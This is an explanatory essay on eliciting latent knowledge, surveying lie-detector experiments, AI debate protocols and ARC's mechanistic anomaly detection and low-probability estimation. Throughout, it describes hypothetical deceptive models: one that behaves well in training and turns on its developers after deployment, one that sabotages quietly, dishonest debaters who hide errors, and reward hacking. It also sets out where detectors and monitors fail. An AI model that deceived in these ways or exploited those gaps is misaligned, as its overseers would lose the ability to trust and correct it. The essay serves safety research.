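Training a lie detector on labelled examples, like training a reporter on easy questions, depends on what the model learns carrying over to other cases. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this with 12 ways of getting models to contradict beliefs they had stated when asked neutrally. They trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to say whether they had lied, using half the types of lie, and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but on new types it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than prompting without training. More varied training data didn't help.

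The detectors transferred best between lies that looked alike. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters also did well on models playing chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting rather than anything about deception. Unreliable labels may also have contributed, since about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them. Larger models did better without fine-tuning, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked.

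Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubted that the models in earlier studies had been lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words without representing them as false. They examined seven existing families of models trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

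They then trained 13 models that stated the hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. To check that the belief affected more than these statements, they asked questions for which it mattered indirectly. For example, a model that secretly believed its user was female had to translate a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they had learned in 78% of such cases.

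The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie in the prompt | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations during an answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the activations when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
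| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but the test favoured it because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues concluded that detectors might help as one of several auditing tools, but thought existing methods fell far short of showing with at least 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal.

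### Reporters for existing models

Some researchers have built something close to ARC's reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in natural language. These oracles can fail in much the same way as the reporter in the vault example. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone, in which case its answers could match those of an oracle that had read the model's knowledge. Oracles also give vague or invented answers, and nobody has a good way to verify that an answer reflects what the model computed.

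*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead tells the model during training how reliable its judge is. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and the reward often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each training prompt described how suggestible the judge was, and the final test described a stricter judge than any in training. The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time on average, against 47.9% after ordinary training on the same rewards, but the method failed in three of the nine runs. Even where it worked, the model may have been simulating a judge who is hard to fool. That is enough for small sums, where a strict judge knows the answer, but it wouldn't help with the perfect photograph, which would fool even a strict judge.

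The same paper cites an earlier experiment that more clearly separates telling the truth from simulating the supervisor. In 2023 researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, mistakes included. A model that perfectly simulated its supervisor would have repeated all of the supervisor's mistakes, while a perfectly honest model would have repeated only those it would have made anyway. The strong models repeated some of the mistakes and avoided others. So models don't always learn to simulate their supervisor, even when training rewards it, but they don't reliably avoid it either.

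### Checking the hidden fact

To score any of these methods, the researchers had to know the hidden fact. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. So researchers can test detectors only on models whose lies they already have some way to detect.

| Study | What the model hid | Could the test separate a direct translator from a human simulator? | How researchers knew the truth |
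|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | Use of a faulty rule | No, as a simulator uses one method throughout | Questions with known answers |
| Cywiński and colleagues | A word, an instruction or a user's gender | No, as the models had learned to deny a particular fact | They planted the secret |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Censored facts | No, as methods could succeed by disrupting the censorship | Facts known to other models |
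| Wang and colleagues | Answers, instructions and a goal | Partly, in the cipher setting | They had the key or the correct answers |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Beliefs stated elsewhere | No, as the labels covered only contradictions they could find | The model's own neutral answers |
| Cooney and colleagues | Planted beliefs and behaviour | No, as the models were trained to deny them | The model's written reasoning |
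| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | Whether a sum was right | No, as simulating a strict judge is enough | Arithmetic |

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by withholding the answers from the method and using them only for scoring, as Wang and colleagues did. This tests whether honesty carries over from facts an overseer knows to facts only the experimenters know. None of these studies could test whether it carries over to facts that no human knows.

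### Paying for human study

Without the competitiveness requirement, developers could return to AI-assisted science, which failed in 2021 only because it might need more resources than ordinary training. No one seems to have measured the resources people would need, even with AI assistants, to learn everything that a large model has learned. A developer therefore can't tell whether the method would need three times the resources of ordinary training or three million times.

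The assistants would also have to be honest, which ARC assumed. One proposal for making them honest is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and break their disagreement into smaller claims until a human can judge one directly. If a programmer AI claims that a large change to some software works, a reviewer AI might challenge a single function, then a single step in it, and finally the version number of a library, which is all the human has to check.

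A dishonest debater can hide a mistake where nobody can find it. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A fast test proves it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A debater who claims it is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges and say that none contains a factor. The opponent knows one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so loses the debate by challenging the wrong range. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in experiments with human debaters.

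Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
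4. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

Alice earns more the further Bob's probability is from the truth, if she gets the direction right. In the primes example, Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably choose a range that doesn't contain it, and Bob's probability will be off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten again, he will be off by about 0.01, so her trick earns her almost nothing.

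### What honest debate costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can hold his own against any dishonest Alice with computation "comparable" to hers. In a theorem of this kind, comparable is a loose term. Bob may need to run Alice's strategy a number of times that grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

Here q is the number of subclaims at each step, n the length of the question, d the number of rounds, and η the advantage that Alice may still gain. Increasing q from 2 to 10 raises q × 2^(3q) from 128 to about 10.7 billion, so the researchers treat q as a small constant.

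The work required also depends on how fragile the argument is. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. A chain of ten deductions that all have to hold has a ρ of 10.

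In the version of the theorem that guarantees correct answers to more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions, η is ε/ρ^(d+1). With ε = 0.01, ρ = 2 and five rounds, η is 1/6,400 and the factor 1/η² is about 41 million. These are upper bounds that omit a constant, and the overhead in real debates might be far smaller. But ARC wanted an overhead nearer to 10%, which this theorem does not guarantee.

Prover-estimator debate is more efficient than having the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for humans to judge, but only when the argument is very stable. If Alice is right but can offer only fragile arguments, Bob can still beat her, so the protocol rejects some true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They corrected the theorem and its proof in July 2026 because an earlier version defined stability wrongly.

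Even with an unlimited budget, the theorem doesn't guarantee ARC's worst-case robustness. It describes debaters at an equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing strategy, but doesn't show that training will get them there. It also allows a small share of wrong answers, which could include the perfect photograph. And it assumes the judge's final verdict is right, much as ARC assumed flawless labels.

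For ELK, the most serious restriction is that an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim, down to those that a human can judge. Debate can bring out knowledge that a model can argue for in human terms, but if there is an ontology mismatch, a predictor may have worked out that the diamond is gone in terms that don't break down into claims that a human can judge. A developer may also want more than honest answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who follow the rules and answer honestly may still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't.

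### A cheaper unsafe rival

If a method worked but needed a lot of computation, its practicality would depend largely on how often developers had to use it. If the vault's search considers a million plans at one unit of computation each, and an honest check takes 10,000 units, checking every plan would multiply the total computation about ten thousand times. Checking only the winning plan would add 1%. The search favours plans that fool the camera, so the owners might have to reject several winners, but even nine rejections for each plan they accept would bring the extra computation to only 10%. Wang and colleagues make a related suggestion that a developer could use an honest model that is too limited to sell to audit the model it does sell.

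This doesn't help if the expense comes in training, or if the vault has to react before a check can finish. If training costs 30 times the normal amount, a developer with a fixed budget has to train a much smaller model or use much less data. Its model will have learned less than a rival's, and may miss tampering that the rival's model would have detected but not reported. The rival can also sell its model for less, so customers or governments would have to insist on the safer one.

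So far, only dropping worst-case robustness has produced methods that people can run on real models. These methods add so little overhead that giving up competitiveness as well would have no obvious benefit. They work imperfectly for facts that humans can put into words and check, and they fail even by standards looser than ARC's. Honesty training still left about a third of answers dishonest, and some probes did no better than chance on ordinary fine-tuned models. Dropping competitiveness has produced a theorem about questions that people can settle by a sufficiently stable argument. Neither relaxation has yet produced a method shown to work for the version of ELK in which no human can check the answer.

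## Heuristic explanations and mechanistic anomaly detection

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned from training honest reporters to explaining a predictor's usual forecasts, but it still required solutions to be competitive and to work in the worst case. ARC wrote in its 2022 post on the plan that it was working on the problem in the worst case. Its own work was theoretical, but it welcomed experiments by other groups, including ones that might produce a practical method for large networks even if the method didn't scale indefinitely. On its website, ARC describes the work on explanations as the most promising approach to the agenda set out in the ELK report.

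### The presumption of independence

A heuristic explanation is a mathematical account of why a model behaves as it does. It supports an estimate without proving it, and humans don't need to be able to read it. Christiano didn't expect anyone to prove that a complex predictor will keep a diamond in place from one moment to the next, but he thought a weaker kind of explanation should be possible.

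ARC bases heuristic explanations on the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they predict that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two.

In *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), Christiano imagines scientists who observe a Game of Life grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the two were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They train a model to predict the readings, and it reproduces the pattern. Internally, the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and runs the rules of the game. The scientists don't know the rules,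 but they can search the model for an explanation.

1. The simplest argument treats every cell as independent. If 10% of cells are alive at the start, 5% are alive after one step and about 0.75% after two. The argument gives no reason for A and B to be related, so it predicts the pattern only as often as coincidence would produce it.
2. A better argument points out a structure. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps through empty space. The random starting grid has about a 0.004% chance of containing one at any given place.
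3. The simple argument suggests that the glider's path will probably be empty. In that case, a glider that passes through A will reach B 100 steps later.
4. The new estimate is that the pattern occurs on about 0.004% of steps. This is 40 times the coincidental rate, though still less than half the observed one.

The argument contains several errors. For instance, it treats neighbouring cells as independent, which they no longer are after the first step. But it identifies the mechanism behind most of the pattern, and the scientists can use the argument without understanding it. When the pattern next occurs, a program can check whether the five cells appeared and whether anything interfered with them. If the five cells did not appear, a coincidence or some other mechanism caused the pattern.

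### From explanation to detector

Applied to the vault, the plan has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts such footage in these cases. If the predictor models physics, the explanation might be that a diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and that the cameras pick up light reflected from it.
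3. When a new plan's forecast footage also shows the diamond, test whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect.

This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, describes its appeal as the hope of detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. MAD also avoids the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, because it doesn't involve training a reporter to answer the question.

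Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage doesn't change, but the usual explanation for this no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. Even an atom-for-atom replica would break the explanation. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement. Christiano thought one could plausibly define any action that left the usual explanation intact as not stealing the diamond.

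Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, as ordinary anomaly detection does, so it may flag an input that looks normal. Let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether the forecast shows a diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the detector has to determine how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted cases, and how much comes from new ones.

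Christiano hoped that the same method would expose a model that behaves well only in training. He imagined a model whose goal is to make paperclips, which predicts videos accurately during training to survive, then gives false predictions after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Its outputs vary with its beliefs about the videos during training, but with its strategy during the rebellion. If a detector could distinguish these two patterns, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. This response might come too late if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and it wouldn't work if nobody could judge the flagged case.

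### Which reasons count as normal

A real model will have many reasons for predicting that the diamond is safe, and an explanation of its behaviour may give tampering a small probability even if no trusted case involves tampering. The Alignment Research Center proposed a cautious rule in which developers choose a threshold ε that they are confident exceeds the combined probability of all the bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour could then be the complete set of good reasons, so the detector flags a new case if even one such set fails to account for it.

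The following example uses invented numbers, with ε set at 0.1%.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Share explained without this reason | Result in a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | 3% | Accept |
| The lock stops a thief | 2.99% | 97.01% | Accept |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.009% | 99.991% | Flag |
| The vault defeats a thief in a very unusual way | 0.001% | 99.999% | Flag |

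Any acceptable explanation must include the lock, because without it the explanation covers only 97.01% of cases. An acceptable explanation can leave out tampering and the unusual defence.

False alarms are therefore possible even on familiar inputs. If ε is one in a billion and a billion equally common mechanisms keep diamonds in place, the detector can leave out any one mechanism and flag the case that mechanism explains. Christiano thought this problem was manageable because developers could lower ε or ask the AI for plans that rely on a more typical mix of reasons.

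The rule also needs some limit on how an explanation can be divided. In the Game of Life example, someone could split "a glider travels from A to B" into two reasons, one for when cell 33,004 is alive at some moment and one for when it is dead. Every new input has some property that was rare in the trusted cases. If the detector may split explanations by such properties, it can always leave out the part that covers the new input, and will therefore flag every new input. ARC needed explanations whose parts were more like terms in a sum than exceptions chosen to suit each case.

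### Explaining for the price of training

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three challenges:

1. Define a heuristic explanation formally.
2. Find explanations of important behaviours that are specific enough to separate a safe diamond from a convincing picture of one.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour is due to a particular explanation.

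ARC expected significant progress on the first and third within six months. It had no simple argument that the second was feasible and called it the main technical risk.

There was a tentative argument that finding an explanation need not be harder than finding the model it explains. Given a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check candidates, finding one becomes a search problem, and gradient descent is already a powerful way to search for models. The simplest hope is that an explanation is no larger than its model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of why its outputs associate "happy" with "smile" might need at most 175 billion numbers. No human could read that, but a computer could search for it while training the model. If both searches tried every possibility, the search for the explanation would take no longer than the search for the model. If training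 instead improves the model by small changes, the argument has to hold at each step, which means no change to the explanation can be larger than the corresponding change to the model.

ARC then showed that this hope was too simple. The Game of Life takes perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining a regularity in it might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation can be larger than the model. ARC answered that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it often arises by chance while the model runs. A search that uses as much computation on random cells as the model does should find the pattern about as quickly. The revised conjecture is that the computation needed to find an explanation is bounded by the computation needed to find and run the model.

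This is the competitiveness requirement in a new form. In 2021, AI-assisted science failed because it might be less efficient than gradient descent. ARC now had to show that explaining a model would not be less efficient than training it. It had removed one source of inefficiency, because an explanation that nobody has to read doesn't have to be found in steps that people can follow. But it still had to rule out a plausible world in which the search for explanations was slower than training.

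The conjecture is also looser than the original requirement in one respect. If finding the explanation takes as much computation as training the model, the total doubles, whereas in 2021 Christiano and colleagues wanted only a small overhead. The conjecture keeps the two amounts in proportion as models grow. According to a reply to a reader's question in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces Christiano's return as executive director, ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. Researchers still hoped, though, to find explanations using only a small percentage of the training computation.

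Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, and he puts the chance of that at "less than 50-50". His main reason for optimism is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain what gradient descent finds. This record is better evidence that explanations exist than that they are easy to find, because mathematicians have often noticed a pattern long before they could explain it.

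He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work unnecessary. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### If explanations are too expensive

ARC compared its conjecture with a more basic one, that someone who already has correct labels can efficiently learn to tell good actions from tampering. It would fail in the kind of case that Christiano suspected no approach to ELK could handle. ARC had no strong argument that either conjecture holds in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample to either. It discussed the more basic one further in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

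One test case comes from number theory. Some quick tests identify "probable primes", numbers that behave like primes in a certain calculation. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, for different reasons. For example, 561 passes Fermat's test for every base that shares no factor with it, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. Mathematicians have better tests that rule out such numbers with high probability. ARC wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could turn the weaker kind of test into the better kind without a mathematician noticing what was different about 561.

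In its 2022 plan, ARC still looked for methods that met the combined standard, but unlike in the builder-breaker game, a method that failed it could be useful. ARC wanted what it called decisive solutions, but attributed less than half of its expected impact to them. If it could not find explanations for arbitrary models, it might still produce algorithms that worked in practice, or a precise goal for interpretability research that let others measure whether they were doing well enough. ARC thought that if a decisive solution turned out to be clearly impossible, it should change how it did research and would have a strong reason to move toward experiments.

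### A chess network and an exhaustive search

The most detailed criticism of the plan comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical. He then wrote a sequence of posts on the obstacles he saw, and ARC publicised the sequence on its website. He gave the ambitious version of the plan almost no chance of working, while his former colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

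One of his objections concerns safe distillation, a simpler task that ARC often studied because it avoids arguments about what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a trusted but slow model, T, that reaches its answers through very long reasoning. They train a much faster model, U, to give the same answers, but worry that U will behave well only until it recognises that it has left training. The detector must flag when U's answer differs from the one T would have given, without taking longer than U. Running T every time would be a perfect check, so safe distillation is hard only because of this time limit.

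Researchers vaguely hoped to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's. Matolcsi replied with a chess example in which T exhaustively searches every possible continuation of the game, which takes exponential time, and U is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine how any part of the network would correspond to a part of the search. He was hardly more hopeful about realistic cases, in which U might answer immediately while T reasons at length and looks things up on the internet.

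In 2026 a reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. ARC described an estimator that would use the explanation and the rules of chess to predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. This wouldn't require matching the explanation with anything. If the program wasn't trying in a game, the estimator would never report this, but the estimated chance of winning would fall because the explanation must include the mechanisms by which trying leads to winning.

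That would avoid Matolcsi's objection, because asking how often something happens doesn't require a trusted model to compare with. But it is still only a hope, as ARC says it can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own satisfaction. The answer also relies on chess having rules that define a win. For an AI that might seize power, the proposed substitute is to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if humans investigated. ARC acknowledges that this fails if the AI could deceive even the investigators. In that case, ARC would again need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe.

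### Explaining the data

A second objection is that the method might be uncompetitive because it has to explain too much. To make its problem fully mathematical, ARC considered using one model to generate inputs, a second to act on them, and a third to detect catastrophes. ARC could then try to explain why the third model almost never reports a catastrophe. But a full explanation would also cover why the first model generates the inputs it does, which is information the second model never needed.

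Matolcsi gave the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. If the search favors such improvements, it may use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception. There would then be no limit on how much more compute the explanation might take than training.

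A commenter replied that developers would have to train the input generator anyway, so if explaining a model adds only a small fraction to its training cost, explaining the generator adds the same fraction to the generator's cost. If the acting model costs 100 units to train, the generator costs 50, and explanations add 10%, the total rises from 150 to 165. Matolcsi agreed that the cost of explaining the generator was not really a separate problem but part of a more general one, that models learn facts from data that nothing inside the model can explain. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the outside world. An explanation has to take that as given, but if it also takes "this model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, it offers no protection.

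One of ARC's researchers answered that the best case for the research was an intermediate goal, a formal framework that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks and that would probably be useful for something. The researcher listed the treatment of such facts, along with false alarms, among the objections that seemed most serious, and later conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem. A reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an earlier overview, had also doubted that any results yet justified basing the whole plan on heuristic explanations.

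A longer and bolder reply appeared in 2026, evidently by Christiano, who mentions being back at ARC. In 2025 ARC had been prepared to accept some facts about pure computation without explanation, such as a chess network's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. That was alarming because ARC might have accepted "the model tells the truth" in the same way. ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely computational. It will accept only facts about the data without explanation, and will prefer the simplest ones from which the model's performance follows. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC should look for something simpler that underlies it.

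ARC also now hopes to learn a single explanation of a network instead of dividing a budget among the things worth explaining. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would be about the same size and would help answer any typical question about the network. ARC would leave details with no structure behind them to the estimator, which can examine more of them with more computing time.

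These changes make the agenda much more ambitious, a point conceded in the reply. They answer Matolcsi's objection by moving the difficulty to an earlier step, the search for explanations, which Christiano thinks is more likely to fail than succeed.

### The benign nanobots

Even a complete explanation that takes little compute might not let the detector identify which new events are dangerous. Matolcsi imagined a set of trusted cases in which nobody uses nanobots. After deployment, a robber sends a nanobot swarm to take the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never appeared in the trusted cases. Matolcsi doubted that a detector could accept this case and still reject camera tampering.

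His colleagues agreed that such false alarms would happen but disagreed with him about how often. He suspected an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough to cause one, while they expected it would take something more outlandish. He admitted the disagreement might not mean much until somebody had an algorithm to test.

Christiano had described the same problem in 2022. If the trusted cases include no attempted robberies, a detector may flag a clever defence as readily as tampering. He thought this might be acceptable when the aim is to catch a deceptive model, since people could review the flagged cases, but it was not acceptable for ELK, which is meant to judge plans unlike any that people have seen.

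False alarms matter under both of ARC's requirements. A detector that is too cautious isn't competitive, because a vault that has to reject its best defences will protect the diamond less well than the unaligned benchmark. ARC was also committed to the worst case, so it couldn't tolerate false alarms even if unusual defences were rare, whereas a developer who cared only about typical cases could.

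ARC's first idea was to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the vault fights off a thief, the diamond stays in place and this causes both sensors to give normal readings. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to deceive each one separately. The detector could therefore look for the latest common cause of the two readings and ignore how that cause came about. In the *Finding gliders* example, this would let the scientists recognise a glider produced by an unfamiliar machine. Christiano wasn't sure the idea would work, and ARC postponed it until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

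### The fragility of tampering

A later proposal relied on the fact that tampering is easy to spoil. If the vault carries out only half of an honest plan, the thief may get away with the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If the vault carries out only half of a plan to tamper with two cameras, one may show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Developers could therefore use the predictor to check what would happen if the vault left out some of its actions, and reject the plan if any omission made the cameras show conflicting images.

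Matolcsi thought this was clever and possibly useful, but he found several gaps:

- A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, too many to check one by one. This worried him least, since a more efficient search could probably find the revealing ones.
- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Leaving out half of the hiring would probably mean that the tampering either succeeds completely or doesn't happen. As he understood it, ARC hoped to remove parts of the explanation instead of physical actions, such as the step in which the hired people reach the second camera. He didn't see how this would work. An honest defence also depends on gravity being constant, and nobody could tell him whether removing that fact would make the cameras disagree.
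- The thief might tamper too. If an honest vault defends every camera and the predictor leaves out half of these defences, the thief gets control of half the cameras and they disagree. The detector then rejects an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.
- The proposal has little obvious connection with heuristic explanations. If plans were written in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and see what the predictor forecast.

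The 2026 reply partly addresses the case in which the vault builds another AI. ARC hopes to give automated researchers the same help it gives human ones, but it doesn't promise that an aligned AI will manage to align the systems it builds. This limits what a solution would have to achieve, but it doesn't help a detector recognise that the vault has delegated the tampering.

Matolcsi also doubted that MAD would catch a model waiting for its chance to seize power. Such a model may behave well in training and later betray its developers for the same reason, that each action helps it gain power in the long run. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training, in which case the trusted cases include sabotage. Christiano's paperclip example suggests that the two kinds of behaviour have different mechanisms, because different things make the outputs vary. Either description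 could be right, depending on how finely the detector distinguishes the model's reasons, and ARC has no settled way of distinguishing them.

### On the back burner

By 2026 ARC had largely stopped working on MAD. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, evidently by Mike Winer (the only Mike among ARC's listed researchers), presents MAD as the last of five ingredients in the plan and the only optional one. Winer thinks MAD would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. But he "can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, although many of them remain optimistic that it is possible. Nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

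Christiano expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all, so ARC has recently spent little time on using them to refer to the causes of what people observe. Experiments such as the one by Johnston and colleagues look for statistical irregularities in a model's activations, so they don't test whether an explanation of its behaviour would do better.

The combined standard ruled out the 2021 proposals, each of which was definite enough for a breaker to describe a model on which it would fail. MAD never became definite enough to be ruled out this way. Even a developer willing to pay ten times as much, or to accept occasional failures, would not know what to build. The standard did make the task harder, since ARC had to handle cases like the nanobots and look for ways to find explanations using no more compute than training. But ARC set MAD aside before it had a method specific enough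 to test against either requirement, and turned to estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic, a question it could at least state precisely.

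## Estimates that compete with sampling

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in a feasible number of test runs. If a developer tests a model 10,000 times and it never fails, its true failure rate might be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. Over a billion requests, the model would fail about 10,000 times at the first rate and almost certainly never at the second.

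*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why ARC reorganised its work around this problem. It starts from a simple training scheme in which a catastrophe detector C, perhaps a team of AI investigators, returns 1 if an output of the model M is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers search for a distribution of inputs D on which the average of C(M(x)) is high, while training M to lower that average. They need a good estimate of the average throughout, and random sampling gives one very slowly when catastrophes are rare.

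Knowing how the detector and the model work can make the estimate much faster. Suppose C returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition's probability separately takes about a million runs, or three million in all. ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated, so it wants an algorithm that can turn an explanation of that structure into an estimate.

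### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimate made by analysing a computation's structure can be at least as efficient as random sampling. In its first version, it says that every network architecture M has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the network's parameters has an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than θ. For any tolerance ε, G must meet three conditions:

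1. It takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² × Var[M(x)], the error expected from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
3. It is mechanistic.

This version has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input, the context c, and requiring G to be accurate on average over random contexts. Since π can't depend on c, it has to contain information that helps with many questions about the network.

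The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Winer's 2026 overview for ARC gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and π offers only a rough argument that its average output is 0. G tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it can't assume the other inputs also give 1. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and π has to supply it.

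The rule applies inside the network too. An estimator can't treat two neurons as correlated just because they moved together in a hundred samples. It may examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them. The rule is this strict because a deceptive model might behave well on everything its developers try, and any method that extrapolates from good behaviour would then make the same mistake as the developers.

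ARC argues that such a restricted method can keep up with sampling because any gap between a rough estimate and the truth has a cause that π can identify. Take a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is roughly estimated at 0.5 but is really 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that several gates share an input, which π can point out. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and by chance the circuit returns 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π specifies which bits matter and G checks the combinations. If G has time for only 512 of them, it counts how many of those give 1 and assumes that half of the rest do.

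### Two requirements as testable conditions

The principle turns ARC's old requirements into statements that researchers can check for a particular kind of network. Competitiveness becomes a limit on G's running time and the length of π, and worst-case robustness becomes the requirement that a π exist for every θ.

As stated so far, the principle is only that a suitable explanation exists for each network. In the 2021 problem, however, the developer had to choose a procedure before knowing what training would produce. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) restores this condition in a "train and explain" version of the principle. For every training algorithm, there must be an explaining algorithm that takes about as long (again up to a constant factor), tracks the training and produces π along the way. ARC describes doubling the cost of training as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

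The new version is also more lenient about failures because it averages the error over the random seeds used in training. With a budget of 10,000 samples, an estimator could have a squared error as large as the output's whole variance in one training run out of 10,000, be exact in the others, and still pass. Under the 2021 rules, one plausible bad run was enough to reject a method. ARC has relaxed the worst-case requirement but not dropped it, since the train-and-explain version still has to hold for every training algorithm.

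Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough to make a model safe. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, while 10,000 samples give an expected squared error of about 10⁻²². The zero estimator is therefore far more accurate than sampling by this measure, even though it is useless. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. Any safety benefit depends on this further improvement, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

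### Cumulant propagation

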